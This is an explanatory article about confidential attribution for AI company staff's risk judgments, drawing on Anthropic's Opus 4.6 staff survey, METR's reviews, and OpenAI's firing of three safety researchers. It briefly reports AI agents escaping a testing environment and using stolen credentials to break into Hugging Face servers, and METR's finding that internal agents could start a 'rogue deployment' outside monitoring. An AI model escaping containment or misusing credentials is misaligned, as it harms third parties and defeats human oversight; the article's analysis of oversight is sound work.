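# Confidential attribution in internal AI risk reporting

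## What confidential attribution is and why AI staff hold back

Confidential attribution is a way of publishing what an AI company's staff think about the risks of its systems. The public reads the employees' judgments without names, while a designated party, such as an auditor or a board committee, knows who said what. The phrase is not an established term in law or in the industry, and it has no recognized inventor.

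The design matters most for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models and publish their own assessments of the catastrophic risk those models pose, called risk reports. A risk report gives the company's position. The researchers who trained and tested the model may disagree with that position or with each other, and outsiders have little way of finding out. Those researchers also get their pay, and sometimes most of their wealth, from the company whose model they would be judging.

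### Who knows the name

Whether a statement is public, confidential or anonymous depends on who can connect it to a person. Everyone can if the statement is publicly attributed, and nobody can if it is anonymous, not even the party that collects it. Under pseudonymity, a lasting label links a person's statements to one another, but nobody can link the label to a name. Confidentiality means that whoever receives the statement knows the name and promises to keep it from others. Under confidential attribution, the statement is also published, and the party that holds the names and keeps them confidential is called the custodian. The table shows who knows the speaker's name in each case, with an outside auditor as the custodian.

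| Arrangement | Colleagues | Managers | Board | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remark in an internal meeting | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Confidential attribution | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pseudonymity | Label only | Label only | Label only | Label only | Label only |
| Anonymity | No | No | No | No | No |

People often confuse anonymity with confidentiality. Newspapers call a source anonymous even when the reporter knows who it is, which makes the source confidential. A staff survey that each employee opens through a personal link is also confidential at best, because whoever runs the software can match the link to the reply.

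The custodian's identity matters a good deal. When Transformer published *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, and the same lawyers would have had to answer a complaint on the company's behalf. An employee who used those channels kept their name from the public but gave it to the people with the strongest professional reason to defend the company.

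### Risk judgments and reports of wrongdoing

A risk judgment is a staff member's estimate or opinion of how dangerous a system or plan is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend) at Anthropic, gave one publicly on X in September 2026. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

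A report of wrongdoing is different because an investigator can check it. If an engineer writes that the company skipped a security test that its own policy required, the investigator can pull the logs and find out whether the test happened. If it did not, somebody broke a rule, and a statute can protect the engineer who reported it. This doesn't work for Hubinger's number, because no log could confirm it, and a competent colleague might look at the same evidence and say 1% or 50% without either of them breaking a rule, so a compliance officer who received the message "I put this at 10%" would have nothing to investigate.

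Most channels exist for messages like the engineer's, because an organization knows how to handle an allegation. It investigates, upholds or dismisses the allegation, and closes the file. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works for legal and practical protections for AI staff, describes OpenAI's policy on raising concerns as the most comprehensive among the frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026), but it is still a whistleblowing policy. Some messages are partly a judgment and partly an accusation, such as "our risk report understates what the testers found." But an employee who thinks that everyone has followed the rules and that the plan is still too dangerous has no obvious channel for saying so.

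### Resigning, leaking and staying silent

Some of them quit. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." By Stanciuc's account, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

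Headlines called Coxon a whistleblower, although nearly all of this is judgment about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo reasonably inferred that "the disagreement was never about the facts." According to the same post, the thread had 169 million views within five days.

That hearing cost Coxon his equity, which he gave up to leave Anthropic, Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He left two months before his stock options would have vested, or become his to keep, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The sacrifice makes him easier to believe, but he is now outside the company. By November 19 he was speaking to protesters at Anthropic's headquarters,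 and he can no longer see how the next model behaves in testing.

Leaving a company does not free people to say everything, either. In October 2026, Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* under his own name. He explains that he chose these moments partly because sharing them would not violate the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed. The events he describes took place between October 2022 and May 2023, more than three years before he published them.

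Hubinger is a counterexample, since he gave a frightening estimate under his own name while working at Anthropic. He added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But he runs the relevant research, and his chief executive was saying something similar that month. A junior engineer whose estimate makes a launch look bad can't infer much from his case.

Other employees talk to reporters on condition that their names stay out of the story. The largest recent example is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which the news site Axios published on November 24, 2026. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain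 or control in internal tests. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several frontier AI employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

This is valuable information and it is hard to use. Mills wrote of sources "inside and outside those companies." Two days later, in Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026), they had become more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Axios's own headline had already moved in that direction. No reader can tell whether the number of current employees was 24 or 6, or how many of them had worked with the models in question. There is no denominator either. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, so two dozen people might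 speak for a majority or for a small fringe. (Nolan's own account of the company's safety culture rests on three former employees and two people familiar with the company.)

The companies could answer only in general terms. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. The pattern is at least two years old. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described similar worries made public through a government-commissioned report.

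Silence is hard to count because it leaves little trace. Movchan Agency tried to measure it in a survey, which Mousicos reported on October 26 in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (2026). Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

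Headlines have overstated how much the 82% figure shows. It covers "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns together, so an employee who let an inflated product claim pass counts the same as one who feared a catastrophe. "AI workers" is a loose category, and the share among people who train frontier models could be much higher or lower. Someone who kept quiet in a meeting may have written to their manager that afternoon. Without the sample size and recruitment method, nobody can calculate the figure's margin of error. The survey is reasonable evidence that some AI workers hold back and that they worry about careers and shares when they do, but it is poor evidence of how many hold back.

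### The expected cost of speaking

A simple model helps to explain these choices. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other harm done to someone because they spoke. The expected cost of speaking is then

expected cost = P(identified) × P(retaliation, if identified) × loss

Suppose, for illustration, that a speaker who is identified has a 20% chance of facing retaliation, which would cost them $2 million. A named speaker is certain to be identified, so the expected cost is 1 × 0.20 × $2,000,000 = $400,000. If the chance of identification falls to 5%, the expected cost falls to $20,000.

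Daniel Kokotajlo risked a loss like this when he left OpenAI. He declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, which put about $2 million of his vested equity at risk. According to AIWI, that was 85% of his family's net worth, and his decision contributed to the Right to Warn coalition of AI company staff. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy that made departing employees sign to keep their vested shares.

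The 5% is the chance that a manager with no other clue correctly guesses which of 20 people made a statement. If the statement mentions a test that only eight people ran, the chance rises to 12.5% and the expected cost to $50,000. An employee who would accept an expected cost of up to $50,000 to get her view on the record would not speak by name, but she would speak if at least eight people, including her, could have made the statement. On a team of five, she would keep quiet.

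Each factor in the formula has its own remedy. Whistleblower law is meant to lower the chance of retaliation, a company can reduce the loss by no longer tying equity to silence, and confidential attribution lowers the chance of identification. With these numbers, confidential attribution has the most room to reduce the expected cost. Halving the chance of retaliation still leaves a named speaker with an expected cost of $200,000, compared with $20,000 when the chance of identification is 5%.

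The model leaves out some factors, most of which would raise the estimated cost of speaking. One is that people weigh a loss of nearly everything more heavily than its dollar amount implies. A standard way to account for this is to value wealth by its logarithm, so that each dollar matters less the more a person has. For someone in Kokotajlo's position, with $2 million at stake out of a net worth of about $2.35 million (85%), a 20% chance of losing the $2 million is then as bad as a certain loss of roughly $743,000. A 1% chance (5% identification times 20% retaliation) is as bad as a certain loss of about $44,000. Both figures are around double the expected dollar losses. Blacklisting would raise the loss further because the person would lose future earnings as well as shares.

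The chance of retaliation also depends on where an employee voices an opinion. A company may tolerate an unwelcome opinion in a meeting but dismiss someone for giving the same opinion to a journalist. If employees identified as press sources faced an 80% chance of retaliation, a 5% chance of being identified would give leaking an expected cost of $80,000. Leaking would have a lower expected cost than speaking by name only if the chance of being identified stayed below 25%.

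Repeated surveys increase the risk. An employee who answers ten surveys, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure, has about a 40% chance of being exposed at least once, which brings the expected cost back up to about $160,000. Managers can also punish on suspicion and suspect the wrong person, so an employee who never spoke may be punished for what a colleague said.

### What full anonymity gives up

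If speaking up is risky because the speaker can be identified, anonymity seems like the easiest remedy. It greatly reduces the chance of identification, though a colleague may still recognize an author from a turn of phrase or a detail that few people knew. The drawback is that the reader doesn't know who made the statement.

Readers of an unsigned estimate cannot ask the writer what it means, as they could with Hubinger. "I put this at 10%" might mean 10% if the company releases the model next month with its present safeguards, or 10% across everything the industry might do in a decade. A board that wanted to act on the number would first need to know which danger the writer had in mind.

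The reader also can't check that the speaker had relevant access, or even worked at the company. AIWI faces this problem in a survey that invites staff at six frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to describe anonymously what keeps them from speaking up. To screen out impostors, it relies on where it recruits people, "trivial" questions that only an insider could answer, and scans for contradictory replies. It promises "no metadata collection" but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on survey completion and navigation patterns. The two statements may refer to different data, but they are still in tension, because every check on whether a respondent is genuine uses some information about the respondent. At best, the checks can establish that someone works at a frontier developer, but not that they ever tested the model they are worried about.

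Anonymity also prevents readers from assessing a forecaster's track record. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If someone gives 10% to each of 40 separate events and four of them occur, that person's next 10% forecast deserves attention. If 15 occur, the person has greatly underestimated how likely the events were. Readers can make this comparison only if they know that all 40 forecasts came from the same source. The questions must also resolve soon, so whether a given safeguard will fail within six months is a useful question, but whether humans will go extinct within a decade is not.

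A pseudonym would preserve an author's track record, since a label is enough to link their forecasts. But it would not show whether the author had access to the model, and a long series of linked statements would give a curious manager more clues to the author's identity than a single statement. A custodian who knows the names can ask authors questions, confirm which systems they worked on, and track their accuracy over several years without showing any of this to management. But somebody could leak the custodian's list of names, or a court could demand it.

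## Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to state publicly whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic knew their names but did not publish them, so the custodian of their identities was also the company whose model they were judging. Five of the 16 at first gave an answer that implied a higher risk, but Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

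### Why a survey carried the claim

A model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up AI progress, and with it many other dangers. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from such automation "very low." The report argued that if Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, it was nowhere near automating all of the company's research.

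Most of the scored tests that would normally settle a question like this had saturated, meaning the model scored too close to the top for them to show what it couldn't do. Opus 4.6 was at or near the maximum score on most tasks in one internal suite of machine-learning problems. On another suite, made partly from scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.613. The suite's designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not be equivalent to an entry-level researcher, so this test could no longer rule that out. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady for a year, though it said it had low confidence in that.

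Anthropic therefore gave the staff survey more weight than a test that had narrowly given the opposite result. There is a decent case for this, because people who work with a model every day notice failures that a scored task misses. Respondents said that Opus 4.6 could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities. Still, in its policy change log for February 10, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

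### How five answers became none

Anthropic asked the 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 in its job grades) within three months. It told them to assume improvements in tooling and in scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Some of their knowledge of the model came from earlier versions, not the final one.

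The survey form is not public, but Anthropic shared the questions with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and reviews developers' risk reports. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey." ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and a higher level called for stricter safeguards. Anthropic told participants at the start that their answers were a main input on ruling ASL-4 in or out. The decisive question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR thought this framing could nudge people toward low answers but rated the problem as minor.

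It criticized the answer options more strongly. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 had privately thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been unanimous and Anthropic could have reported it in the same words, which makes the survey a poor basis for calling anything "very low."

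Eleven people chose the lowest option, and Anthropic contacted the other five by direct message. It disclosed and explained their answers in the system card for Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model. According to the card, as quoted by METR, these respondents had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report contained only one sentence on the outcome: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

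That sentence was wrong by one person. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different." In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

| Stage | Under 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
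|---|---|---|---|
| Survey form | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the direct messages | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As the Risk Report implied | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The error concerns only one of 16 people, but it matters because the claim of unanimity doesn't hold if even one answer is unresolved.

Contacting only the five also biased the result, even if every message was neutral, because checking only the alarming answers can lower the count but not raise it. Suppose, for illustration, that four of 16 employees believe the model meets the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Three believers and three doubters then give a high answer, while the fourth believer is among the ten who give a low answer. Messages to the six correct the doubters' mistakes and reduce the count to three. The correct count is four, but nobody messages the other ten, so the fourth believer's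 mistake remains.

METR worried that employees might find it harder to give an answer that implies high risk in a conversation than on a form. It called this a minor issue and had no reason to think that the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

### What METR made of the evidence

METR began its official review on March 6, 2026, and sent Anthropic two versions on April 27. In the original, METR judged the Risk Report as it stood. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, including acknowledging the missing answer.

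Both versions concluded that the risk was very low, but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR could reach both conclusions because it had also run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the rating if the original Risk Report had been its only evidence.

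Most of that reassurance arrived after the release. This is a problem for using a staff survey to decide whether to release a model, because the survey mattered most when there was the least evidence to check it against. METR had been in a similar position a month earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible," but found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without the weeks of uneventful public use.

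METR also doubted that the respondents were calibrated, because its randomized trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it skeptical of people's estimates about their own work. The survey's figures give some support to that doubt. Respondents estimated productivity gains from the model of between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Different jobs account for part of the spread, but it is hard to believe they account for all of it.

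The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and none had held the view, up to about 17% of the wider staff could have held it, at 95% confidence. METR rated the sample size as a minor issue, which seems right if the 16 were surveyed as experts, but not if they were meant to represent the company's staff.

A more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had asked about replacing a researcher entirely. METR pointed out that AI could accelerate progress enormously without fully replacing anyone, by doing all the engineering, running every experiment and analyzing the results while humans still chose the direction of research. A bigger or better survey would not have met this objection, because even honest and accurate answers from all 16 employees would not have addressed that possibility.

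Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review under a nondisclosure agreement, and it could also veto publication because the review process was still a pilot. It made no redactions and allowed the review to be published. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. Allowing a critical review that it could have stopped counts in Anthropic's favor. The veto power still weakens the reviews as a series, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

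### If METR had held the names

The survey had no outside custodian, so what follows is inference. Using one would not have required unprecedented access. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR (2025) interviewed key Anthropic employees and read an unredacted draft of a critique by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

If the 16 forms had gone to METR with names attached, and Anthropic had received only the totals, METR could have asked all 16 respondents the same follow-up questions: what they took the threshold to mean, what probability they gave, and how much they had used the final version of the model.

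METR would then have known how many of the five had misread the question and how many had understood it and changed their minds. Anthropic's explanation covers both groups but doesn't give the number in each. The numbers matter because a misreading is not evidence about the model, while the strength of a change of mind as evidence depends on what prompted it, and a message from one's employer is not an ideal prompt. METR would also have had a good chance of learning what the person who never answered believed.

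It could also have weighed the answers. If the five had used the final model more than anyone else, their first answers deserved extra attention. There was less reason to worry if they had mostly used an early version, or had expected much more than "modest" improvements in scaffolding. The employee who reported an eightfold gain in productivity may have been one of the five, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell.

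The public would have learned more than it actually did, though less than METR. For example, METR might have reported in one sentence, without naming anyone, that three of the five had misread the question, one had changed their mind and one still thought replacement was more likely than not (these numbers are invented). Readers would have known that there was a disagreement and that someone without a stake in the launch had looked into it.

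If METR had held the names, the rating would probably have stayed the same. Anthropic's account of the five is plausible, and they might have told METR exactly what they told the company. An outside custodian also would not improve calibration, since employees who misjudge their own productivity would misjudge it when reporting to METR too. And if Anthropic had kept its veto, it could have blocked the sentence about the five, so holding the names is of limited use to a custodian without the right to publish the count.

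The five would also not have been completely hidden. A manager with the list of 16 participants and a published count of five would know that each person on the list had a 31% chance of being one of them. On the illustrative figures used earlier (a 20% chance of retaliation and a $2 million loss), the expected cost of a high answer would be $125,000. That is well below the $400,000 faced by a named speaker, but above the $50,000 the hypothetical employee would accept. The estimate is on the high side, because a manager can hardly punish 16 people to reach five. In the real survey, though, whoever sent the direct messages knew which five to write to.

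### The August report and METR's autumn reviews

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report rated the risk from automated research as "low." The February rating was "very low," and the best task-based tests had saturated by then. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the rating as unchanged but held with noticeably less conviction.

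The threshold had changed too. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the threshold is reached if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. This improves on asking about one junior researcher because it covers METR's concern that AI could accelerate progress without fully replacing researchers. But somebody still has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI, and no test measures that directly.

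Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The individual views behind a company judgment like this can vary widely, as the February productivity estimates did. The models were also improving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

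The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a heading for Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, but none for objections from employees.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company still had a veto. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company reviewed the text. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

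The section on automated research received a far closer review. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data, and the terms METR disclosed this time allowed Anthropic to redact non-public information and METR to say that Anthropic had done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

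In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which limited how far readers could follow METR's reasoning. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a serious reason, since faster AI progress is the danger under review. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

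METR could publish its evaluators' opinion. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a majority of them thought the company's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast. This does not flatly contradict Anthropic's "not yet," because it concerns October rather than July, and well-specified tasks are only part of research. But both estimates are close to the factor of two that the scaling policy treats as critical, so a modest difference in judgment could decide whether Anthropic is above or below it.

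A count of staff opinion would be most useful when the technical evidence has to stay secret. Outsiders can't redo the analysis in that case, so the next best thing is to know how opinion divides among the people who have seen the evidence. A count of how many Anthropic researchers think progress has become twice as fast would give competitors little information beyond METR's published conclusion, but it would show the public whether "not yet twice as fast" is a consensus or the view of a narrow majority. The survey would still need better questions than February's. METR has recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for probabilities below 1%.

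### Whether staff can put a dissent on record

Under the scaling policy, employees' comments do reach Anthropic's leadership. Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and Anthropic asks for internal feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive that feedback and decide whether to approve the report. They pass the report, their decision and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission.

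So a critical comment can reach people above the chief executive, but usually after the decision. However, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

The policy also requires Anthropic to share the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic's reason is that employees who know what the public version leaves out can raise concerns if the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the risk. Two hundred people is less than 4% of a company of more than 5,000, but still far more potential objectors than the 16 who answered the survey.

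Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions serious enough to stop readers from assessing its conclusions. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on April 29, 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The review may be private. The Trust had not used this power for the August report, according to Mowshowitz, who thought it should next time. The policy does not tie the power to employees' views, so the Trust is not obliged to act however many of the 200 readers object.

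None of these rules gives an employee the right to record a dissent. In its provisions on Risk Reports and governance, Anthropic does not promise to include a disagreement in the report, to publish how many people disagreed, or to keep a critic's name from the chief executive. The separate channel for noncompliance accepts anonymous reports, but it exists for breaches of the policy, and an employee who thinks a "low" risk rating should be "moderate" is not alleging a breach. The policy also bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, but this mainly protects employees who are willing to be named.

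The policy entitles external reviewers to a nearly unredacted Risk Report and lets them publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information, which is a stronger position than METR had in the spring or in October. It does not entitle them to the internal feedback, so they might not hear such an objection. METR has still seen some of Anthropic's internal criticism, including an internal review of the February report's section on automated research, because the company chose to share it.

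## Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees may tell an outside evaluator things they would not put in a company survey. But the evaluator may publish what it learns, and the company may then ask who supplied it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating how they handled sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

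### What four companies let METR publish

METR had been gathering confidential information from AI companies since early that year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring.

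Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

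Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval, so this was a gain in independence. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide strong accountability. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so a company that disliked its private report could have left without readers ever knowing it had taken part. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

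The need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected the text. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. Still, an evaluator that hesitates to make embarrassing claims of its own about a company might also hesitate to publish an embarrassing count of what the company's staff believe.

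Companies could also have METR anonymize information about them, so that METR knew which company a fact concerned but readers did not. The protection was limited, because a random guess among the four participants would be right a quarter of the time. METR's summary of the report describes protections for the companies but none for the employees who supplied the information.

Much of this access depends on individual employees. For example, an Anthropic employee started a separate exercise with METR in which testers played an attacker. At OpenAI, Korbak was one of the people who dealt with outside evaluators.

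### The Hugging Face incident and the dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a commentary that sides with whistleblowers.

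OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access." About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Koch, OpenAI fired Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni two days later.

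OpenAI defended the decision on X on October 9, writing that it had "parted ways" with the three after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company said that its work required a high degree of trust but did not specify what each person had done. Koch quotes another statement in which OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures."

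The researchers dispute this. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with external parties "outside the mandates of our jobs." Their individual accounts differ a good deal, though:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he says he received no further details.
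- Balesni had been working with executives and the board on a commitment across AI companies to keep models' reasoning understandable to humans. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before he shared them. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." He believes that the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
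- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and that she reported it within minutes.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have had the job of talking to METR and still have sent it something, or used a channel, that the policy prohibited. OpenAI could then have fired him both for mishandling information, as it says, and over his contact with METR, as he says. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to see the policy and a record of what he shared. According to Koch, OpenAI had provided no further evidence by October 12. Even if everything the three say is true, it would be wrong to say that OpenAI fired them all for talking to METR, because Wang's account does not involve an evaluator.

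Confidential attribution would not have helped Korbak. OpenAI knew he was talking to METR because that was his role, and the dispute is about what he passed on, not an unnamed opinion about risk. Confidential attribution is more likely to affect the people who still work there. The three said in their letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had chilled a culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety.

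Nobody has measured this effect, but the cost model can illustrate how large it could be. Suppose the dismissals raised the hypothetical employee's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 20% to 40%. She would then speak only if at least 16 people could have made the statement, up from at least eight. Her estimate could rise even if OpenAI is right about the violations, because she has no more evidence than the public does and may reasonably wonder whether her own conversations would pass an investigation.

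### Why employees censor themselves before reviewers

Employees had reasons to be guarded with outsiders long before these dismissals. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss self-censorship as a limitation of reviews in which an outside party checks whether an AI company follows its own safety rules. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or peers, or expect that speaking up will change nothing.

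Shared financial rewards can also discourage employees from reporting risks. The authors cite a study in which employees sometimes acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. An engineer whose manager would never punish her may still keep quiet to avoid costing her friends a payout, and hiding her name from the manager would do little to change that.

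The remaining causes are legal. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may worry that talking to a reviewer would breach them. A review showing that the company knew of a danger and did not respond could also help prove negligence in court, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer that employees say less, even if its safety team wants the opposite.

However, Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with upper management. Their remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections and clear instructions about what confidentiality agreements cover and what employees should share with reviewers.

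Clear instructions might have prevented much of the argument at OpenAI. If a liaison has a written list of what he may send an evaluator and through which channels, either side can show whether he followed it. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but Balesni was removing sensitive details himself, which suggests he thought he could share the rest.

I would be more careful with two of the other suggestions.

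The paper recommends private interviews that are "credibly anonymous," but an interviewer can see who is talking, so the interviews can be confidential at most. It also proposes bonuses for compliance. If the size of a bonus depends on how well the review goes, it becomes another shared reward for keeping quiet.

The paper draws on research from auditing and other industries, not on trials of these remedies at AI companies. It deals with whether a company complies with its safety rules, which it distinguishes from whether those rules are adequate. Most risk judgments are about adequacy, so a compliance reviewer would hear them only by asking employees what they think of the rules.

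### Anthropic's terms for METR

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, are more likely to hear such opinions. On October 15, six days after OpenAI defended the dismissals, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access." Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they assess.

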